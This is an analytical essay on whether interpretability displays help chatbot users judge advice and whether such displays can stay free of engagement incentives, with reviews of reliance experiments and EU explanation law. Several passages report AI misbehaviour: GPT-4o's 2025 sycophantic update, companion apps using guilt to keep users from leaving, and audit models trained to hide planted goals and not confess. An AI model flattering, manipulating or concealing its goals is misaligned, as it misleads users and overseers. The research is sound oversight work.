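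Even a fully visible mechanism can make errors harder to notice. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. People who could see a two-input formula predicted its output better than those who couldn't. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much to look at. A dashboard could likewise distract the café user from an obvious problem with the advice. The gain in prediction is less likely to carry over, because nobody can work out a chatbot's output themselves as people could with the two-input formula.

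### Accepting right and wrong answers

Researchers measuring appropriate reliance need both $r$, the share of right answers that people accept, and $w$, the share of wrong answers that they accept. The difference $r - w$ measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that raises $r$ and $w$ by the same amount makes people more likely to accept answers but no better at judging them.

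Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. People had done worse than chance on these questions in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound better than the right ones. Palod and colleagues' chatbot was also wrong half the time.

| Study | Shown with the answer | Accepted when right, $r$ | Accepted when wrong, $w$ | $r - w$ |
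|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| | Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
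| | Full visible reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations didn't make people worse judges overall.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation (54.0% and 54.2%) and accepted more of the right ones. These figures don't show what the paper concludes, that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point drop could easily be chance.

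Overall accuracy can hide all this. If a chatbot is right with probability $q$, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

With $q = 0.5$, meaning the chatbot is right half the time, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that users are right 47.7% of the time with explanations and 52.6% with sources. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with explanations (72.1%) than with sources (69.2%), but only because explanations make them agree more often with a chatbot that is usually right. A company could therefore truthfully report that its display improves users' decisions even if the display only makes them more likely to agree with the chatbot.

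*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped people work with older AI systems. More than 1,600 people classified reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made them more accurate, but adding explanations to its stated confidence brought no further improvement. Palod and colleagues recount that the explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. A fair test of a display should therefore compare it with something simple, such as a confidence figure, as well as with no display.

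Unlike these tasks, the café plan has no answer key. The nearest equivalent is to check whether the chatbot's praise depends on the plan. If the chatbot would have criticised a clearly bad café, its praise is some evidence that this one is good, but if it would have praised anything, the user should ignore it. A display could help by showing which is true, though it can't show whether the café will succeed.

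### Explanations that make checking easier

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources, unlike explanations, raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when a source contradicted it. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, for example by giving population figures that didn't fit its conclusion. However, some earlier experiments found that citations increase trust even when they support a claim poorly.

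The explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity too early. For right answers without sources, the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question dropped from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer included an explanation. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that some explanations work because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 people, an AI suggested the way out of a maze. Highlighting the route made suggestions for hard mazes much easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong ones. It saved little effort in easy mazes and made little difference there. Higher rewards for correct answers also made people more careful.

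Someone with savings at stake has a lot to gain from checking a model's response, but most displays of the model's internals don't make that easy. Users can't tell by looking whether a bar marked "honest" is wrong, the way they can see whether a highlighted route runs through a wall.

The format of an explanation also affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. People identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time with a format that states a plan before carrying it out. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (13, against 11 for the plain text). Each percentage rests on fewer than 50 judgements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, designers shouldn't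 choose a display by asking people which one they like.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), had 199 people swap ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

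A chatbot could ask the café user to write down the plan's biggest weakness before showing its verdict. This would need no access to the model's internals, so a display would be worth building only if it worked better. Doing this for every reply would be tiresome, but it might be reasonable before a large financial decision. Letting users request an explanation is a milder option. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations were particularly effective when users asked for them or when the AI had done something unexpected.

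### What a useful display would need

No trial has tested a display built on all of these lessons, so what follows is inferred from experiments on other kinds of explanation.

The display should answer a question the user has. The café user wants to know whether the chatbot would have praised a worse plan, which a wheel of six personality traits doesn't show. The answer should be a prediction the user can check. "Excitement detected" predicts nothing, but the user could test the claim that "a calm version of your message would probably get a more cautious reply." This kind of statement also helped Hong and Roth's volunteers because it connects the explanation to a new case.

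The display also needs to state how often such predictions are wrong, and detection and false alarm rates can mislead users about this. Suppose a display flags replies in which the user's excitement caused the praise. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If excitement caused the praise in 100 out of 1,000 replies, the display correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 180, so two thirds of its warnings are false. Users need to know how often a warning is right, which depends on how common the problem is in conversations like theirs.

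Finally, users should be able to change something and see what happens. TalkTuner's controls let users do this with the chatbot's assumptions about them. *Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) argues more generally that people understand a system by manipulating it, not by receiving explanations of it. The paper's tool is an early prototype that users haven't yet tested.

The closest test so far is *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people without a background in machine learning. It shows a grid of words that roughly indicate what a model's activation contains at each token and layer. Users can intervene on the model without writing code. For example, they can enter one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, then drag a cell from the first grid to the second. This replaces the activation in the real model, which may then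 place the Colosseum in Paris.

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular visual introduction to transformers, in a study of 61 non-experts. The test of learning was inconclusive. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 ran prompts of their own, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. The PatchLens lessons invited people to try their own prompts, so this difference may not reflect greater curiosity.

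In their earlier workshop, 13 philosophy students used a more technical tool. Nine of the ten who completed the workshop found something potentially interesting in a model, but the group struggled to establish whether their findings were general. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that when a change has no effect, a beginner can't tell an informative result from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. A display for the café user should therefore include a ready-made comparison. For example, a button could rewrite the message in a neutral tone, run it ten times and show how many replies still recommend investing.

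Such a button needs no access to activations, so a trial would have to test what internal readings add. One group could have only the button, a second could also see readings from their own conversation, and a third could see readings from someone else's. Everyone would then predict how the chatbot would respond to edited versions of their message, and the researchers would run those versions to check the predictions. If the second group predicted no better than the third, the readings would not be helping them understand the chatbot, even if they felt informed.

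## Whether such an account is independent of engagement goals

Interpretability readings can help users predict what a chatbot will do and still serve the company that runs it. How likely this is depends partly on how engagement goals get into a model, since the same pressures that put them there could also shape what users are shown.

### How approval enters a model

The most detailed account from inside a company is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started a full rollback four days later.

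OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores a model's responses with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

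This can happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose a candid reply about the café scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

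Training favours the candid reply under the first weighting and the flattering reply under the second, although both replies kept the same scores.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and later said this was the wrong decision.

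This early assessment comes from the company itself and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The company thinks several changes contributed. Still, the assessment shows that a company can train a model to seek approval without intending to. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage praise that people later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

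The commercial motive is more direct in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so longer use tends to bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The companions responded to 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In one example, a companion mentions a selfie it took that day and asks whether the user wants to see it.

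In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that rewards thumbs-up ratings would therefore probably get a model that flatters people, while one that rewards minutes of use might get a model that annoys them in ways that keep them typing.

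The replies alone don't show where the tactics came from. A developer may have instructed the companion to use them, training may have rewarded them, or the model may have imitated clingy goodbyes in human writing. Distinguishing these causes would be a good use for a display.

### The argument for independence

The argument that a display can avoid these pressures has five premises:

1. A model that learned to write text people approve of may also explain itself in ways that win approval.
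2. Training did not reward the model's internal values for how they look to users.
3. Researchers fit the method of reading those values to the model's computation, not to users' approval.
4. The people who select, name and colour the readings do not do so to serve engagement.
5. Users' reactions to the display do not feed back into training.

Therefore, an account based on such a display is independent of engagement goals.

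The premise about text only explains why anyone would want an alternative to the chatbot's own words, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The premise is also easy to accept because it is qualified with "may". The GPT-4o update shows that the balance between accuracy and approval in training can shift without the developer noticing, and a user can't tell from an explanation which of the two shaped it. These points weaken the objection that training also rewards accuracy and that users don't usually rate a model's reasoning separately from its answer.

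### Training rewards the text

Until now, ordinary users have hardly ever seen a chatbot's activations, so they could not reward attractive ones. Reinforcement learning makes this point more exact. In its simplest form, training changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that response, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The right-hand side raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. Nothing in $R(y)$ refers to activations. Two versions of a model that write the same responses with the same probabilities earn the same reward, however different they are inside.

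Training does change the activations, because changing the text requires changing the computation that produces it. But it changes them according to their effect on the text, not how they would look when displayed to users. Similarly, a restaurant owner who hires cooks only by the taste of their food influences everything that happens in the kitchen, but gives the cooks no reason to make the kitchen look good to diners.

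Training a model to please users might also make the display look reassuring, even if nobody rewarded the display itself. Suppose users prefer praise that sounds sincere. To write it, the model may rely on a representation of a sincere tone, which a display might label "honest". The provider would then have measured a real feature of the model but given it a misleading name. The provider could test the label by raising the supposed honesty value. If the chatbot then sounds more earnest but is no more willing to criticise bad plans, the label is wrong.

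The premise about internal values is plausible for most current chatbots, but it doesn't have to hold, because developers can reward internal values. Pruthi and colleagues trained models so that their attention weights didn't reveal which words the models relied on, and a company could do something similar with any display it can compute during training.

### Approval can return through the labels

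Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations and a probe to predict a known property. Neither training objective depends on whether users like the resulting explanation, which is the strongest part of the argument for independence.

The words are another matter. They often come from chatbots that people trained partly on approval.

| Kind of reading | What researchers fit the numbers to | Where the words come from |
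|---|---|---|
| Attention heatmap | Nothing beyond the model itself | The user's message |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Reconstruction of activations | Usually a language model |
| Probe | Examples with known answers | The designers |
| Trait vector | Differences between contrasting replies | The designers |
| Verbaliser's description | Often reconstruction, after imitating a chatbot's summaries | The verbaliser, itself a modified chatbot |

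A language model might label a feature "encouraging the user" rather than "flattering the user" because its own training favours kind descriptions. Across thousands of labels, a small bias like this would make the chatbot look better than it is. Scoring labels by how well they match text might not reveal the bias, since both labels match the same passages.

Using models from different companies helps a little. Karny and colleagues used Claude Haiku to write the contrasting instructions for their trait vectors and GPT-4.1-mini to check the replies, so that Haiku would not judge its own work. But if companies train their models on similar feedback, the models may share a bias toward kindness. A better check would be to ask people to read the passages that activate a feature and choose between a flattering and an unflattering label, without telling them which company's model is being studied.

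An interpretability reading can be independent of engagement goals and still be inaccurate. Labels can be wrong, and verbalisers can invent details, for reasons unrelated to engagement.

### Choosing what users see

The weakest premise is the one about the people who design the display. A model produces far more readings than anyone could show, so a designer has to choose among them. If the designer works for a company that wants users to return, a few reasonable-looking choices could turn accurate readings into an advertisement. The designer might include "empathy" but not "approval-seeking", colour agreement green, or hide readings below a threshold that flattery rarely reaches.

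In Karny and colleagues' first trial, a display was followed by higher trust but did not make people more confident in predicting the chatbot. A company that tests ten designs and keeps the one users trust most could therefore end up with a display that explains nothing, even if no one there intended to mislead users.

Explanations of targeted advertising offer a precedent, because the company that profits from the targeting also writes the explanation. Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature in 2014. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked the explanations by running their own ad campaigns, so they knew how the ads had been targeted. According to Privacy International's summary of the study, published under the same title, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Quartz reported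 that one explanation gave location as a possible reason even though the researchers had not specified a location.

The Quartz article also reports that people found it less creepy to hear that they were loyal to a brand than to see their exact purchases, though they wanted explanations to be specific too. A company that followed the first preference would make its explanations vaguer to keep users comfortable. A chatbot's explanation would similarly say "being supportive" instead of "responding to signs that you are lonely".

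*Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), which audited Facebook's ad controls and explanations with the help of users, reports that a 2023 update added a list of past activity that influenced which ads a person saw. Machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the ads produce this list. It resembles a display of a chatbot's internals more closely than the old feature did, because one model's output explains another model's behaviour and the same company runs both. The audit proposes that the part about advertisers should include every advertiser choice that led to the person being targeted.

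That standard is harder to apply to chatbots. Facebook already has a short list of an advertiser's choices, but nobody has a complete list of what caused a chatbot's reply. Andreou and colleagues' method carries over better, because an outsider can create a case with a known cause and check whether the explanation includes it.

### When users rate the display

Suppose the provider adds a display beside each reply and keeps the thumbs-up button. Users now rate the reply after seeing both, so the reward is no longer $R(y)$ but

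$$R\big(y, D(h)\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the model's internal values and $D(h)$ is what the display shows. From then on, training rewards internal values partly for how they look. No engineer has to decide on this. It follows from putting a display on the same screen as the rating button and leaving the training process alone.

Within one version of a model, the same conversation always produces essentially the same activations, so training can't select a better-looking computation for the same words, but it can favour different words that produce one. If replies that begin with "To be honest" make an "honest" bar longer, and users reward the longer bar, the model will learn to begin that way without giving better advice.

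A company could also make the selection by choosing between versions. Suppose two candidate chatbots give equally good replies, but users give a thumbs-up to 64% of the first one's replies and 60% of the second's, only because the first one's activations produce a more reassuring display. If the company releases the first and repeats this at every update, after several rounds the model's display will look much better than the original model's did. This is a realistic way for a display to lose its independence, since OpenAI released the 2025 update largely because test users responded well.

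The provider can block most of this. It could exclude rated conversations from training if the user saw the display, or show the display only after the user has rated the reply. It could also compare new versions using only people who never see the display. Since the sycophancy episode, OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, but that would help only if someone noticed that the display had begun to make the model look better than it is.

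The premises about internal values and feedback can hold with these precautions. Otherwise, the argument applies to a display only at launch, and even then it depends on who chose the readings.

### An accurate display of a flattering model

Independence is a property of the account, not the reply, so an accurate account of how a flattering chatbot reached its reply can be independent of engagement goals even though the chatbot serves them. The café user may find this more useful than an account of an honest chatbot's reply, because it gives them a reason to discount the praise.

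Users could easily assume that an independent explanation means an independent reply, and a label such as "independent explanation" beside the reply might encourage this. They may also take a lack of unflattering readings as proof that the chatbot is good.

One way to test the display is to use it to show people readings from a model known to flatter, and see whether they notice the flattery. If the display looks the same for that model as for a more candid one, it has failed, whatever the company's motives were.

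### Two models that compute the same reply

Can a display reveal an engagement goal at all? Imagine two chatbots. One company trained the first to keep users coming back, and another company trained the second to be helpful. Both happen to process the café message in exactly the same way, with identical activations, identical attention weights and the same enthusiastic reply. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their internal values and $D$ is any rule for turning such values into a display, then

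$$h_1 = h_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(h_1) = D(h_2)$$

The displays must be identical, so no heatmap or list of features could show the user which company wanted them to come back. The models differ in their history, which a reading of one computation doesn't contain.

An intervention might distinguish the chatbots if their weights differ. Changing an activation puts each model in a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the two could then respond differently. If the weights are also identical, no experiment on the models can distinguish them, because they are the same model and only their histories differ.

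For this one message, the user seems to have lost nothing, since the two replies have the same causes and are equally good or bad as advice. The motive matters for later messages, because the two chatbots may respond differently when the user says goodbye, asks whether to cancel a subscription or wonders whether to talk to a friend instead. It also matters for updates, because the first company will keep training its chatbot to retain users.

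The thought experiment is extreme, and two separately trained chatbots would almost never match so exactly. Training for retention probably leaves traces. Whether a display can pick them up depends on the form they take:

- The model may represent the goal and use it. A companion might represent "the user is about to leave" and then "keep them here" before it mentions the selfie. If suppressing the second representation removes the selfie, the provider has good evidence of an engagement goal at work. The feature for reward models' supposed quirks that Lindsey and colleagues found is a comparable case.
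- The model may have only a habit. If users' ratings taught the chatbot to praise plans, it could do so without representing approval or return visits at all. A display could show "praise" and perhaps the circuit that leads to it, but the wish to please users would exist only in the company's choice of reward.

In the café case the second seems more likely, since a thumbs-up rewards praise whether or not the model represents the reason for the reward. A display that shows no engagement goal is then correct about the model but doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. To find that out, someone would have to examine the reward signals and the training data, or compare versions of the model from before and after the company added users' ratings.

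### Searching for goals that researchers planted

Researchers can test tools for finding hidden goals by planting the goals in a model themselves. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the approach to 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours, including flattery, emotional bonding and deference to users, closely resemble engagement goals.

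The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Further training then taught all the models not to confess when asked. They kept the behaviour but admitted to it far less often, which suggests that training can make a model's self-explanations less reliable without removing the behaviour.

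An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model through conversation and one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
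| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations, but they need more control over the input than a normal chat window gives. Marks and colleagues had already used two of them, which have the model write the user's side of the conversation or continue plain text. In both cases the model no longer answers as an assistant, so it may reveal things it learned to hide in that role.

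Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Learning an engagement goal from users' ratings has more in common with learning from example conversations, since the model learns from replies and not from descriptions of itself, so these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to find such a goal with a feature display.

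The results for particular behaviours are more encouraging, but they don't strengthen the case for displays. The auditor reliably identified flattery and emotional bonding by talking to the model alone, because those behaviours appear in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find. The auditor identified it in 17 of 64 runs through conversation alone and in 41 of 64 with summaries from Petri, a tool that holds test conversations over many turns. Someone worried about a chatbot's flattery should probably test its replies to many people and plans before looking at activations.

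Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence didn't always lead to a correct answer. The auditor sometimes used a tool too little, failed to tell useful evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from what it saw. A stronger auditor might do better with the same evidence, but the café user, who has one conversation and no training, would probably do worse.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the value of internal readings depends on the flaw in the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. The flaws here were biases in clinical settings. All three interpretability tools helped an AI auditor find biases about race, but one of them, steering, reduced the auditor's recovery rate for biases about age by 0.21. The paper argues that researchers should measure what such tools add beyond conversation with the model,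 because anyone with access to activations could also question it. It makes sense to measure this for users too.

### Who could supply the reading

The provider is in the best position to supply a display and has the strongest reason to shape it. To make its choice of what to show more credible, it could publish a rule in advance, such as "show the five features whose removal changes the verdict most, whatever their labels". The rule could still be a bad one, but outsiders could notice if the provider stopped following it.

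An outside auditor could check this by recomputing displays from the original conversations. The auditor wouldn't need to repeat all of them. If the provider had altered a share $s$ of its displays, the chance of finding at least one altered display in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If 3% of accounts are altered, an auditor who checks 100 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs a random sample, the users' permission or another lawful way to read their conversations, and proof that the model being audited is the one that wrote the replies. This check would catch false readings but not a biased rule, which the auditor would have to judge separately. Auditors rarely have such access now, and one whom the provider pays and can replace may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings.

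Users who run an open-weight model can take the readings themselves, without a company controlling what they see. This is the most independent option currently available, but it has drawbacks. Users need suitable hardware and some skill, and they usually rely on labels that other people's language models wrote. The readings describe only the open model, so they are weak evidence about a closed one. Users can also bias the account themselves. For example, someone who likes a chatbot's praise for their café may try several displays and settle on the one that suggests the praise is sincere.

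Of these options, I expect a provider's readings combined with an auditor's random checks to reach the most people, because few users will ever run their own model. Providers would need outside pressure to agree to this, since they gain little by letting someone check whether their displays are too favorable.

### What European law requires

Some of that pressure could come from the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this wording appears in the right of access and in the rules on what organisations must disclose when they collect data. It also describes a related provision that protects people from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

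The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the right of access involves in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found their credit standing insufficient. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

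These requirements are close to what a good display would need. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. The point about algorithms applies even more to millions of activations, which no customer could read. The suggestion about different data is equivalent to resending the café message in a calmer tone. The judgment doesn't mention neural activations, and a company could probably meet its terms without showing any.

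The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the company's. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. A similar arrangement could let an auditor inspect a chatbot's internals without the developer having to publish its weights.

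The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those under point 2. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

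Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the company that built it. A lender using another company's closed model might have no access to its activations. The lender could still explain what role the model's output played in the decision, as the article requires, but not how the model arrived at that output.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets out. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems under Annex III until 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on this classification, so people probably can't make much use of it until then. For high-risk systems already on the market by that date, the Act generally applies only once their design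 changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Neither right would help the café user much. The chatbot praised a plan, but no organisation made a decision about them, such as refusing them a loan or a contract. They decide for themselves whether to invest, so under these provisions the provider owes them no explanation of the praise.
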